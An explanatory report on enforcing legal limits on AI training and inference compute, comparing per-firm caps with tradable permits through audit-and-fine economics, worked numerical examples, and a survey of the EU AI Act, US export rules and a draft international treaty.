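# Enforcing limits on AI compute: caps for each firm or tradable permits when monitoring is imperfect

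## Compute limits and the two ways to divide them among firms

A compute limit is a legal ceiling on the computing work that firms may use to develop or run artificial intelligence (AI). No government is known to have imposed one on its own developers, but researchers have begun to draft them. A regulator that sets a total for a whole industry must still divide it among the firms, a problem economists have long studied in pollution control. The regulator can give each firm a fixed cap, or it can issue permits that add up to the total and let the firms trade them. Either way, enforcement is difficult because audits cost money, the law limits fines, the regulator cannot observe all computing, and only the firms know what compute is worth to them.

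### What compute is and how to count it

People in the field use "compute" both for hardware and for the work that the hardware does. Here it means the work. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step on numbers that may have a fractional part. The law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has traveled. A chip's performance, in FLOP per second, is then the car's speed. For a group of identical chips the sum is simple:

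compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip commonly used as a yardstick, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 50% utilization, a thousand H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days.

Chips are easier to count than operations, so some rules refer to capacity instead. One measure is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same performance. US export law uses another, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or 15,824. Capacity only approximates the amount of computing a firm does, since an idle chip counts as much as one in constant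 use.

Developers use compute for training, research and inference. In training, they adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, using large amounts of data. In research, they run experiments to improve their algorithms and data. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run, but according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, all the answers from a widely used system can together take several orders of magnitude more. These activities can overlap, as when a company uses AI agents to write its research code, which is both inference and research.

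A model's compute total depends on what work is counted. Published estimates of "training compute" usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns. They leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU's count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to log all of their compute in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), sort it by purpose and publish the result. Their aim is to move compute out of research that makes AI more capable. In an invented example, restraint reduces that research from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, and 51 percent then goes to serving customers. The company's total compute need not fall. An aggregate limit, by contrast, fixes the total compute that all regulated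 firms together may use in a period, and whoever writes it must decide which activities count.

### Thresholds and limits

A threshold is an amount of compute that a developer may exceed, but doing so brings legal duties, such as reporting a model to the government or testing it for dangerous capabilities. A limit is an amount that a developer may not legally exceed.

Accuracy matters more for a limit than for a threshold, because a threshold set too low creates unnecessary paperwork for some developers, while a limit set too low stops harmless work. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using training compute only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because it is an imprecise indicator of harm. Proponents of limits accept much of this but disagree that compute should serve only as a filter.

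One of their proposals is a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they form the Technical Governance Team. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states to halt progress toward AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. For training, the draft has three bands:

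- Above 10^24 FLOP, training runs are illegal. For further training of an existing model the ceiling is 10^23.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a run needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the facility.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.

Scher and colleagues call 10^24 FLOP the "Strict Threshold", but it is a limit in the sense above. It would already rule out a training run like that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which they estimate took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. To slow evasion, the draft bans groups of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24.

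They would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute goes into training it. But they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, so compute has to serve as a proxy. How good a proxy it is remains a large, separate question. They call their numbers best guesses and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

The draft's ceiling applies to each training run rather than to each firm. A developer that obtained the approvals could carry out many runs just below 10^24 FLOP and keep serving customers with existing models. The draft therefore limits the size of a single run but sets no total for the industry that could be divided among firms.

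### The law in late 2026

Existing law regulates domestic developers through compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act, which the Parliament and Council adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's developer then has additional duties, but if it meets them, it may train a model ten times larger. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced a compute threshold for reporting, the first in force anywhere. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which had its own compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

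Several competing bills were before Congress in late 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes one of them, a private draft by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. It would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. The law firm's account includes no cap on compute.

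The closest thing to a compute limit in force is a US export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns compute that foreign firms rent. The bureau, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, already required a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. Those companies could still rent time on the same chips in data centers elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. Under the new rule, suppliers need a license for advanced chips if they know that an overseas data center will use them to provide a large amount of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

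National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the amount as 12 million TPP, which the newsletter ChinaTalk converts to roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that rented out more than this before the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a license. The bureau decides case by case whether to license firms above this amount, so it is a limit only for firms that do not receive a license.

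Some details of the rule are relevant to any scheme that counts compute. The bureau adds up the capacity of "linked" data centers, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share work as a unified whole. Otherwise a supplier could split a large cluster into small ones on paper. The bureau also exempts compute that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as those in online shops, because it sees less danger in that use. The rule depends on an agency's willingness to apply it, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain. The rule does not apply to American developers, and by ChinaTalk's reading it does not yet cover Chinese firms that rent from data centers inside the United States.

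An earlier American rule, the "AI Diffusion Rule" of January 2025, came closer to rationing. It would have given most countries that were neither close allies nor under embargo a default allocation of advanced chips. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) puts this allocation at 790 million TPP for each country, or about 50,000 H100s. Countries that gave the US government satisfactory security commitments could have received up to twice as much. Small orders had a separate allowance of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The rule set a true quantity limit, but it limited exports to countries rather than the work of domestic firms. The government never enforced it, and the rule of November 2026 formally rescinded it.

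As of early December 2026, we have found no jurisdiction that limits the quantity of compute for domestic developers, though one may exist. The case for caps or permits on compute therefore has to rest on theory and on experience with other goods.

### Caps and permits

Suppose a government adopts an aggregate limit. With firm-specific caps, the regulator sets an amount for each firm, which the firm may not exceed or sell. With tradable permits, the regulator issues rights that add up to the aggregate limit. Each permit allows its holder to use one unit of compute in the period, and holders may sell permits they do not need. Whether the regulator gives the permits away or auctions them, a firm's legal maximum is the amount of compute covered by the permits it holds after trading.

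Caps let the regulator control how much compute each firm uses. That is valuable if the danger is that one firm gathers a great deal of compute, or that particular firms have any at all. The MIRI draft reflects the first concern by restricting the size of a single run, and the American export rule reflects the second by depending on where a customer has its headquarters. A permit market addresses neither concern unless the regulator also restricts trading.

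The case for permits is that they move compute to the firms that value it most without the regulator needing to know which firms those are. The economist John Dales proposed markets in rights to pollute in 1968, and David Montgomery worked out their formal theory in 1972. The approach has since spread well beyond pollution. Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, cites both men as forerunners of a scheme in which importers must hold certificates that exporters earn and sell.

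Kranz's comparison of certificates with tariffs carries over to compute fairly directly. He shows that governments could reach the same pattern of trade with well-chosen tariffs and subsidies, but they would need to know every country's costs precisely and revise the rates whenever those costs changed. With certificates, the price adjusts instead. His guarantee that each country meets its target holds only if somebody measures imports and exports correctly. Compute permits have the same attraction and need the same kind of measurement, as do caps, because either kind of limit means little if a firm can use compute without the regulator noticing.

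### A running example

A simple example with two firms shows why the choice between caps for each firm and tradable permits matters. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from data on real laboratories.

The marginal value of compute, meaning what one more unit is worth to a firm, falls as the firm uses more, because it carries out its most promising projects first. An extra unit is worth 12 − q to firm A and 8 − q to firm B, where q is the firm's own use. These values are net of what the firms pay for chips and electricity, so without a limit each firm would use more compute until an extra unit was worth nothing to it, at 12 units for A and 8 for B. The regulator sets an aggregate limit of 10 units, half of the 20 that the firms would otherwise use.

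The values of the first q units add up to 12q − q²/2 for firm A and 8q − q²/2 for firm B. The table compares three ways to divide the 10 units, assuming both firms obey.

| Division of the 10 units | A uses | B uses | Extra unit worth to A | Extra unit worth to B | Value to both firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal caps | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 75 |
| Permits after trading, or caps that fit the firms | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 79 |
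| The same unequal caps, given to the wrong firms | 3 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 63 |

Trading leads to the allocation in the middle row however the permits are first divided. Suppose each firm receives 5 permits. Another unit is worth 7 to A, and B would lose about 3 by giving one up, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. They stop trading when A holds 7 permits and B holds 3, because a unit is then worth 5 to each of them. In a competitive market, 5 is also the permit price. At that price, A pays B 10 for two permits that are worth 12 to A and 8 to B. The combined gain is 4, which is the difference between the first two rows.

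A regulator could reach the same result with caps of 7 and 3 if it knew which firm was which. It may know that one firm values compute more than the other but not which one, because the value depends on research plans, unreleased algorithms and expected sales that the firms keep private. Asking the firms would not reliably identify them, since firm B gets a value of 19.5 from 3 units and 31.5 from 7, and so would gain under caps by claiming to be firm A. If the regulator guessed, it would be right half the time, and the total value would average 71 (79 when it guessed right and 63 when it guessed wrong). Equal caps would do better, with a total of 75.

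This comparison counts only value to the firms. If the regulator had a safety reason to keep every firm below 6 units, it would want to prevent the trade that creates the extra 4 in value.

In the example, a firm that uses more compute than its cap or permits allow faces a fine of 20 for each excess unit. Neither firm values any unit at more than 12, so the fine would deter every violation if it were certain. But the regulator checks only some firms in any period, so a firm considering a violation will compare its gain with the expected fine, which is 20 multiplied by the chance of having to pay.

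## How audits and fines hold one firm to its cap

The comparison of a gain with an expected fine comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treated an offense as an economic choice. A person commits an offense if he expects to gain more from it than from any other use of his time and money, and a higher chance of conviction or a harsher punishment lowers that expected gain. The same reasoning applies to a firm considering whether to exceed its compute cap.

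### The deterrence condition

Suppose a firm has a cap of s units. In each period the regulator audits it with probability π, and an audit always reveals how much compute the firm used. The firm then pays a fine of φ for each unit above the cap, so an excess unit costs it πφ on average. Because the marginal value of compute falls as use rises, the first excess unit is the most tempting. If even that unit does not pay, no later one will, and the firm obeys as long as

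marginal value of compute at s ≤ πφ

With equal caps of 5 in the running example, another unit is worth 7 to firm A and 3 to firm B. If the fine is 20 per excess unit, the regulator must audit A with a probability of at least 7/20 = 0.35 and B with a probability of at least 3/20 = 0.15 to hold them to their caps. If it cannot tell the two firms apart, it must audit both with a probability of at least 0.35.

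The condition assumes that firms are risk-neutral, meaning that a 35% chance of paying 20 is as bad for them as paying 7 for certain. Only the product of the probability and the fine matters to such a firm, so the regulator could raise the fine to 200 and audit A with a probability of 0.035. Becker recognized that because audits use up inspectors' time, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another, the cheapest policy would be a very large fine and almost no audits. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, add that an offender cannot pay more than he owns, so in the simplest version of the theory the best fine is his entire wealth. Much of their survey concerns reasons for lower fines, including people's dislike of risk and the chance of punishing the innocent.

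There is also some evidence against relying on rare, huge fines. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. In his model, this means that offenders like risk, so a small chance of a huge fine would deter them less than the product of the chance and the fine suggests. But these were crimes like robbery and burglary, so the finding may not apply to AI companies.

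A firm responds to the audit probability it believes it faces. If people need a year or more to notice a change in enforcement, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, extra audits may achieve little in the meantime. The regulator could announce the audit rate instead. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares announced and undisclosed audits for another duty, removing people's data from AI models trained on it. In the paper's model, announced audits are more cost-effective because the announcement commits the auditor. Commitment matters for compute too, because a regulator that expects every firm to obey will see each audit as a waste of money, but if it stops auditing, the firms have no reason to keep obeying.

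### When audits are too rare

If the audit probability is too low, a firm exceeds its cap, but only until another unit of compute is worth exactly the expected fine. At a probability of 0.20, the expected fine is 4 per unit, so A uses 8 units, at which point another unit is worth 12 − 8 = 4. The three excess units are worth 16.5 to A and cost it 12 in expected fines, for a net gain of 4.5. B still obeys its cap because another unit is worth only 3 to it.

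| Audit probability for each firm | Expected fine per excess unit | A uses | B uses | Total use (limit: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Some economists would not call these violations a failure. The regulator in Polinsky and Shavell's basic model weighs each offender's gain against the harm. It tolerates some violations whose harm slightly exceeds the gain, because preventing them would cost more than it would save. To do this for compute, a regulator would have to estimate the harm from one extra unit. A regulator that has only an aggregate limit to enforce will aim for full compliance instead.

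A's violation stays moderate because its fine grows with the excess. Under a flat fine, the same for one excess unit as for seven, A would have no reason to stop at 8 units. If it violated the cap at all, it would go to 12, for a gain of 24.5. "Marginal deterrence" is economists' term for the incentive to keep a violation small. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate it with a polluter whose waste does $100 of harm per gallon dumped into a lake. If his expected fine rises from $100 for one gallon to $500 for five, he has the right incentive at each additional gallon.

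The regulator can also make the rate rise with the size of the excess. Suppose the rate starts at 20 per unit and climbs steadily by 10 with each unit of excess. The fine is then 25 for one excess unit and 60 for two, instead of 20 and 40. At an audit probability of 0.20, A now exceeds its cap by one unit rather than three. But full compliance still requires a probability of 0.35, because the rate on the first bit of excess has not changed. If the law limits the total fine, a steep schedule may have to start at a lower rate, which makes small violations harder to prevent.

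### Audit errors

Real audits make mistakes. Let β be the share of violations that audits miss, and α the share of compliant firms that they wrongly accuse. To keep the algebra short, consider one violation as a whole, with a single fine F. If a firm violates its cap, it pays with probability π(1 − β). If it obeys, it still pays with probability πα. What should deter it is the difference:

extra expected fine from violating = π(1 − β)F − παF = π(1 − α − β)F

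The firm obeys if the violation is worth no more to it than this amount. Polinsky and Shavell, who give the formula in their survey, credit Png (1986) with the point that false accusations also weaken deterrence, because a firm that obeys can still be fined. A one-percentage-point increase in α weakens deterrence exactly as much as the same increase in β.

If a law limits fines to 3% of annual turnover, a company with a turnover of $50 billion can be fined at most $1.5 billion. The EU's AI Act sets a 3% maximum for fines on providers of general-purpose models. Those fines do not enforce a compute limit, so the figure only indicates how large a fine legislators have been willing to authorize.

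If a violation is worth $0.6 billion to the firm, the fine is $1.5 billion and audits are perfect, the regulator needs an audit probability of 0.6/1.5 = 0.40. If audits instead miss 20% of violations and wrongly accuse 5% of compliant firms, deterrence falls to 75% of its former strength (0.80 − 0.05), and the required probability rises to 0.6/(0.75 × 1.5), or about 0.53. At that rate, a firm that always complies can still expect to pay about $40 million per period in wrongful fines.

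The regulator could miss fewer violations by accepting weaker evidence, but this can weaken deterrence. If β fell from 0.20 to 0.10 while α rose from 0.05 to 0.20, deterrence would drop to 70% and the required probability would rise to 0.57.

Errors also depend on what the firm does. In Lin and colleagues' model, a company that deletes data less thoroughly is easier to catch, so the auditor can sometimes inspect less even as deletion requests increase. A large compute excess is probably easier to detect than a small one, though this depends on what inspectors can see. Near the cap, measurement error may make firms too careful. Polinsky and Shavell describe how people take more precautions than the law requires when the authorities observe those precautions imprecisely. A firm whose compute is measured imprecisely might likewise stay well below its cap, and the industry would then use less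 compute than the aggregate limit allows.

### Gains larger than the fine

More frequent audits can deter violations only up to a point, because the audit probability cannot exceed 1. Even if the regulator audited the company in every period and never made a mistake, a violation worth $2 billion would still leave a profit of $0.5 billion after the maximum fine of $1.5 billion. With the error rates above, certain audits would deter only violations worth up to $1.125 billion.

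A maximum also weakens fines that rise with the excess. Suppose that in the running example the law limits the total fine to 60, which A reaches at three excess units. At an audit probability of 0.35, A would still gain less from a small violation than the expected fine. But beyond three excess units, more compute adds nothing to the fine, so A would use 12 units and gain 24.5 against an expected fine of 21. To deter this, the regulator now needs an audit probability of 24.5/60, or about 0.41.

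Settlements also weaken deterrence, because accused firms settle when that leaves them better off than a trial would. Polinsky and Shavell note that the state may be able to make up for this by raising the penalty, but not if the penalty is already at the legal maximum. If our company could count on settling for $1.2 billion, the audit probability would have to be 0.50 rather than 0.40 to deter the $0.6 billion violation, even with perfect audits.

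These rates are high compared with those of other agencies. American tax authorities audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995, according to Polinsky and Shavell. At that rate, deterring a violation worth $0.6 billion would take a fine of about $35 billion. A compute regulator would have far fewer parties to audit than a tax office, so 40% or 50% may be realistic.

If audits and fines are not enough, the regulator can try to take away the gain itself. The auditor in Lin and colleagues' model not only fines a company but also orders it to carry out the deletion it skipped. A compute regulator might order a firm to delete a model that it trained with excess compute. Suppose such an order removed the entire gain G. The firm would keep G only if it escaped detection, and with perfect audits it would obey if

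(1 − π)G ≤ πF, or π ≥ G/(G + F)

For the $2 billion violation, this gives a required probability of 2/3.5, or about 0.57, whereas before no audit rate was high enough to deter it. For the $0.6 billion violation, the required probability falls from 0.40 to 0.29. These figures are the best case because they assume the order removes the whole gain, and a firm might already have sold access to the model or learned from it how to build a better one. If the order removed only half of the gain, the regulator would need a probability of 0.80 to deter the $2 billion violation.

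The law can also punish the people responsible. Polinsky and Shavell argue that personal criminal liability may be worth having even if the company could pay any fine, because the company may not be able to control its employees through pay and the threat of dismissal alone. They would use prison only after fines have reached their maximum, since prison is costly to society and fines are not.

The regulator could also suspend a firm's right to operate large computing clusters. If our company had to close for a month, it would lose about $4 billion in revenue, well above the maximum fine. A suspension would also hurt its customers, but the regulator would never have to impose one if every firm obeyed and audits made no false accusations. With an audit probability of 0.50 and a false accusation rate of 5%, however, it would wrongly suspend an obedient firm about once in 40 periods.

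### Self-reporting

A regulator can save some audits by getting violators to report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how to do this without weakening deterrence, and Malik (1993) analyzed self-reporting independently. The regulator offers violators who report a reduced fine, set at or slightly below the expected fine for staying silent. Violators then have no reason to stay silent, and the regulator doesn't have to audit those who confess. A violation still costs about as much as before, so the number of violations doesn't change.

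In the running example with an audit probability of 0.20, A exceeds its cap by three units and expects to pay 12. If the regulator lets A report the excess and pay 12, A loses nothing by reporting, and the regulator has only B left to audit. The expected number of audits per period falls from 0.40 to 0.20, but total use remains at 13 units, three above the limit.

The saving therefore depends on some firm exceeding its cap. Suppose the regulator wants full compliance and raises the audit probability to 0.35. A now obeys and has nothing to report, so the regulator has to audit both firms at 0.35, just as it would without self-reporting. Kaplow and Shavell make the general point that more frequent audits deter more people, all of whom then join the pool that the authority must check.

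Self-reporting also saves little if the regulator pays for enforcement whether or not anyone confesses. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a police officer who waits beside a road for speeding drivers. If one driver confesses, the officer still has to wait for the others. The same would be true of inspectors stationed permanently at data centers, as in the MIRI draft treaty.

Kaplow and Shavell compare the reduced fine to a tax on the harmful act. This is a drawback for a compute cap, because A would in effect buy three extra units for 12, and a regulator that set the cap for safety reasons may not want to sell them. The scheme fits accidental violations better, such as a training run that uses more compute than its developer planned. An early report might let the regulator stop the run, much as early notice of a toxic leak makes the leak easier to contain.

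### Audits based on past conduct

A regulator can also audit a firm more often after catching it over its cap. Winston Harrington analyzed such schemes in 1988, when economists were puzzled that many firms obeyed pollution rules despite rare inspections and small fines. For example, a regulator might audit firms on an ordinary list with a probability of 0.10 and firms on a watch list with a probability of 0.30. Any firm it catches goes on the watch list and stays there until it passes an audit.

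Suppose the company with a maximum fine of $1.5 billion can gain $0.6 billion from a violation in every period. Suppose also that audits are perfect and that the company cares about the future as much as the present. On the ordinary list, it violates its cap and makes $0.45 billion per period after expected fines. On the watch list, the expected fine rises to $0.45 billion, which is not enough on its own to deter a violation worth $0.6 billion. But the company has another reason to obey there, because it can return to the ordinary list only by passing an audit.

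That return brings the company an advantage of $0.45 billion in the first period. In each later period, the expected advantage is 60% of what it was in the period before, because the company might have changed lists anyway. The return is therefore worth 0.45/0.40, or $1.125 billion. If the company violates its cap while on the watch list, it gives up a 30% chance of this return, worth about $0.34 billion, on top of the expected fine. The total cost of about $0.79 billion exceeds the gain from violating, so the company obeys for as long as it is on the watch list.

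Over time the company spends a quarter of its periods on the watch list, and the regulator audits it in 15% of all periods. The company obeys some of the time under this two-list system, but it would never obey if the regulator audited it with a constant probability of 0.15.

A watch list does not reduce the auditing needed for full compliance. A company that obeys on both lists loses nothing by moving to the watch list, so the threat of a move does not deter it, and the regulator still needs an audit probability of 0.40 on the ordinary list. The threat works only if the watch list also hurts obedient firms, for example through a smaller cap or disruptive inspections. If a stay on the list cost an obedient company $0.9 billion, the ordinary audit rate could fall to 0.6/(1.5 + 0.9) = 0.25. Higher fines for repeat offenders, which Polinsky and Shavell discuss, are another way to make a record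 of violations costly, but the regulator cannot use them if it already imposes the legal maximum for a first offense.

A record can also help the regulator decide whom to audit, since past offenders may be more likely than others to offend again. Suppose the regulator in the running example does not know which firm is A and audits both with a probability of 0.20. Only A violates its cap, so once the regulator catches a firm, it knows which one values compute more. It can then audit A at 0.35 and B at 0.15, for an expected 0.50 audits per period, instead of the 0.70 it would need for full compliance without this knowledge. But catching A takes five periods on average, during which the two firms together use 13 units instead of 10. This knowledge can also go out of date. If B made a discovery that made compute more valuable to it, an audit probability of 0.15 would no longer hold it to its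 cap.

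## How enforcement changes when permits can be traded

A firm with a fixed cap weighs the expected fine against its own marginal value of compute, which the regulator cannot see. A firm in a permit market can always buy another permit, so cheating saves it only the price of that permit. That price is the same for every firm, and the regulator can look it up. This changes how often the regulator has to audit each firm and what happens when it audits too rarely.

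### One permit period

In the running example, a permit period could go as follows:

1. The regulator issues 10 permits, 5 to each firm, and records them in an electronic registry.
2. The firms trade. Every sale passes through the registry, so the regulator always knows how many permits each firm holds.
3. The firms use compute for training, research and inference.
4. At the end of the period, each firm reports how much compute it used.
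5. The regulator audits each firm with probability π, and an audit reveals the firm's true use.
6. Each firm surrenders one permit for every unit that it reported or that an audit found. A firm that is short pays a fine of 20 for each missing permit.

The EU's carbon market, the largest in the world, has followed a similar calendar. *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets* (Borri, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies receive free allowances by the end of February, report the previous year's emissions by the end of March and surrender allowances by the end of April. An accredited verifier must certify every report, not just a random sample. A company that misses the deadline pays €100 for each missing allowance and must still surrender the allowance.

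A firm that has used more compute than its permits cover has little reason to admit it, because doing so guarantees a fine of 20, far more than the price of a permit. It will instead report less than it used and hope to escape an audit. A firm that violates its permit limit has therefore usually filed a false report too, which the law can punish separately.

### The permit price and the audit rate

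At a permit price of p, firm A uses compute until another unit is worth p to it. Since that unit is worth 12 − q, A uses 12 − p units. By the same reasoning, B uses 8 − p. The price settles where their combined use equals the number of permits:

(12 − p) + (8 − p) = 10, so p = 5

A then uses 7 units and B uses 3, after A has bought two permits from B.

Suppose A considers using the last of its seven units without a permit. It would save 5 by not buying the permit. It could also stay legal by giving up that bit of compute, but this would cost it about 5 too, because it has already bought permits up to the point where more compute is worth exactly the price. The gain from cheating is therefore 5 per unit. B gains the same amount, even though it values compute less, because it has sold permits until its own last unit was worth 5. Either firm obeys as long as

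permit price ≤ πφ

With tradable permits and a fine of 20, the regulator needs an audit probability of 5/20 = 0.25 for each firm. With equal caps, it needed 0.35 for A and 0.15 for B, or 0.35 for both if it could not tell them apart. These figures do not show whether permits also cost less overall.

Stranlund and Dhanda (1999), in *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System*, showed that this holds for any number of firms in a competitive market. At a given permit price, more audits make a cheating firm buy more permits but don't change how much it pollutes. The size of its violation also doesn't depend on its technology. If an AI company finds a way to get more out of each unit of compute, it will use more compute and buy enough extra permits to cover the increase, so its violation stays the same. A regulator with a fixed budget should therefore audit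 all firms equally, if audits cost the same everywhere and all firms face the same fines. Under fixed standards, the regulator should instead concentrate on the firms for which compliance is most expensive.

The regulator can also use the permit price to track changes in how much firms value compute. Suppose B makes a discovery and now values compute as highly as A does. Under a cap of 5, another unit would be worth 7 to B instead of 3, and the regulator might not notice. In a permit market, the price would rise from 5 to 7, and the regulator could then raise the audit probability for both firms to 7/20 = 0.35.

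The law could also set the fine as a multiple of the permit price. If the fine were four times the price, an audit probability of 0.25 would be enough at any price. But if the audit probability were slightly lower, the expected fine would always be less than the price, so no firm would buy a permit.

Penalties for false reports reduce the number of audits needed. Stranlund and Chavez (2000), in *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with a Self-Reporting Requirement*, found that self-reporting can save audits in a permit market. The saving can come from an additional fine for lying, whereas in Kaplow and Shavell's scheme for fixed standards it comes from some violators confessing. If that fine were 5 for each hidden unit, the required audit probability would fall from 0.25 to 5/25 = 0.20. Requiring firms to hand over the missing permits later, as the EU does, would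 have the same effect if a permit still cost 5 by then.

### Evidence from experiments and real markets

The theory predicts that firms' private values stop affecting their violations once they can trade. *A Laboratory Investigation of Compliance Behavior under Tradable Emissions Rights* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2005 working paper, published in a journal in 2007) tested this with 176 students in 36 sessions of eight people each. The students chose how much of a fictitious good to produce and needed one permit for each unit. Another unit was worth 18 − q to half of them and 18 − 2q to the other half, where q is the quantity produced. Each group of eight shared either 28 or 56 permits, which they traded in a five-minute auction each round. They could produce without permits, but they faced an audit with a probability of 0.35 or 0.70 and a fine that rose with the size of the violation.

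As predicted, valuing production more did not in itself lead students to cheat more. But students whom the theory predicted would buy permits had larger violations than those it predicted would sell them. The buyers were usually the students who valued production more. When Murphy and Stranlund gave those students 13 permits each and the others only one, the students who valued production less became the buyers and had the larger violations.

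In other sessions the students could not trade, so their permits worked as fixed caps. In those sessions, students with high private values had significantly larger violations and responded more strongly to stricter enforcement. Private values mattered under caps but not in the market, which is the theory's main prediction.

Murphy and Stranlund also used the experiment to test whether only the product of the audit probability and the fine matters. They compared frequent audits and low fines with rare audits and high fines, keeping the expected fine the same. Permit prices did not differ significantly, which supports the assumption of risk neutrality, at least for students who earned about $14 from their decisions. Stricter enforcement also raises the permit price, which makes cheating more tempting, but violations still fell overall in a companion experiment they published in 2006.

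One possible reason buyers cheat more is that trading takes effort. Suppose each side of a sale in the running example has to spend 0.5 per permit finding a partner and agreeing on terms. The price is still 5, but a permit now costs A 5.5 and brings B only 4.5. The required audit probabilities become 0.275 for A and 0.225 for B. If trading were so difficult that the firms gave up on it, they would be back to caps of 5, with required probabilities of 0.35 for A and 0.15 for B.

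In data from 2005 to 2022, Borri and colleagues found that about 37% of the companies in the EU's carbon market made no trades in a given year. The true share may be lower, because a corporate group that trades through one subsidiary can appear in the registry as one active company and several inactive ones. The companies that did buy allowances often waited until April, the month of the deadline, when the price rose by about 9% on average. A compute regulator would have to set its audit rate high enough for such price peaks. If the permit price rose by 9%, from 5 to 5.45, the required audit probability would rise from 0.25 to about 0.27.

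Compliance in permit markets has been very good. In the EU data it was close to 100%. Stranlund and Dhanda report perfect compliance from 1995 to 1997 in the American sulfur dioxide market, which covers power plants. A Los Angeles program had a few violations, which officials blamed on firms misunderstanding the rules. Fixed limits had a much worse record in the United States. *Marketable Pollution Permits with Incomplete Enforcement* (Keeler, 1990) cites a government study from the late 1970s, which found that 65% of the polluters in its sample had exceeded their air pollution limits at some point.

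The difference cannot be credited to trading alone, because the permit markets also had stricter monitoring. A compliance rate of 100% means only that firms surrendered enough permits to cover their recorded emissions, and it leaves out any emissions they concealed. In a compute market, the compliance rate would likewise leave out any computing done in data centers that firms hid.

### When enforcement is too weak

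Suppose the regulator in the running example audits each firm with a probability of only 0.20. The expected fine for a missing permit is then 4, and neither firm will pay more than 4 for a permit. Keeler describes the expected fine as a ceiling on the permit price. At a price of 4, A uses 8 units and B uses 4, so total use is 12 units, two above the limit.

With caps of 5 each, the same audits lead to a total of 13 units, because A uses 8 and B uses all 5 that its cap allows. The total is lower with tradable permits because B gives up its fifth unit of compute, which is worth less to it than the 4 it gets for selling the permit. A buys this permit and still uses 8 units, so its violation shrinks from three units to two.

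| Audit probability | Total use with caps of 5 each | Total use with permits | Permit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.15 | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 16 | 16 | 2 |

Permits have no advantage when the audit probability is 0.15 or less, because the price is then too low for B to give up any of its 5 units. They also have no advantage over caps that fit each firm, since caps of 7 for A and 3 for B would lead to the same total use as permits in every row.

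In the table, the price is low because A is cheating, but a regulator that relies on the price could miss this. Dividing the price of 4 by the fine of 20 gives 0.20, the audit probability already in use, so the regulator might conclude that enforcement is just strict enough. A price that equals the expected fine is a warning sign. The regulator can check for cheating by auditing more often. If the price rises too, firms were probably violating the limit.

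In *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant*, Malik (1990) found that violations lower the permit price whenever audits are random or depend only on the size of the violation. In both cases, permits still end up with the firms that value them most. They may not if the regulator audits large firms more often. Suppose firm A is three permits short and faces a fine of 60. If every additional unit of compute raises its audit probability by one percentage point, even when A buys a permit for it, that unit costs A an extra 0.6 in expected fines. A will then use less compute than an equally productive firm that obeys the law.

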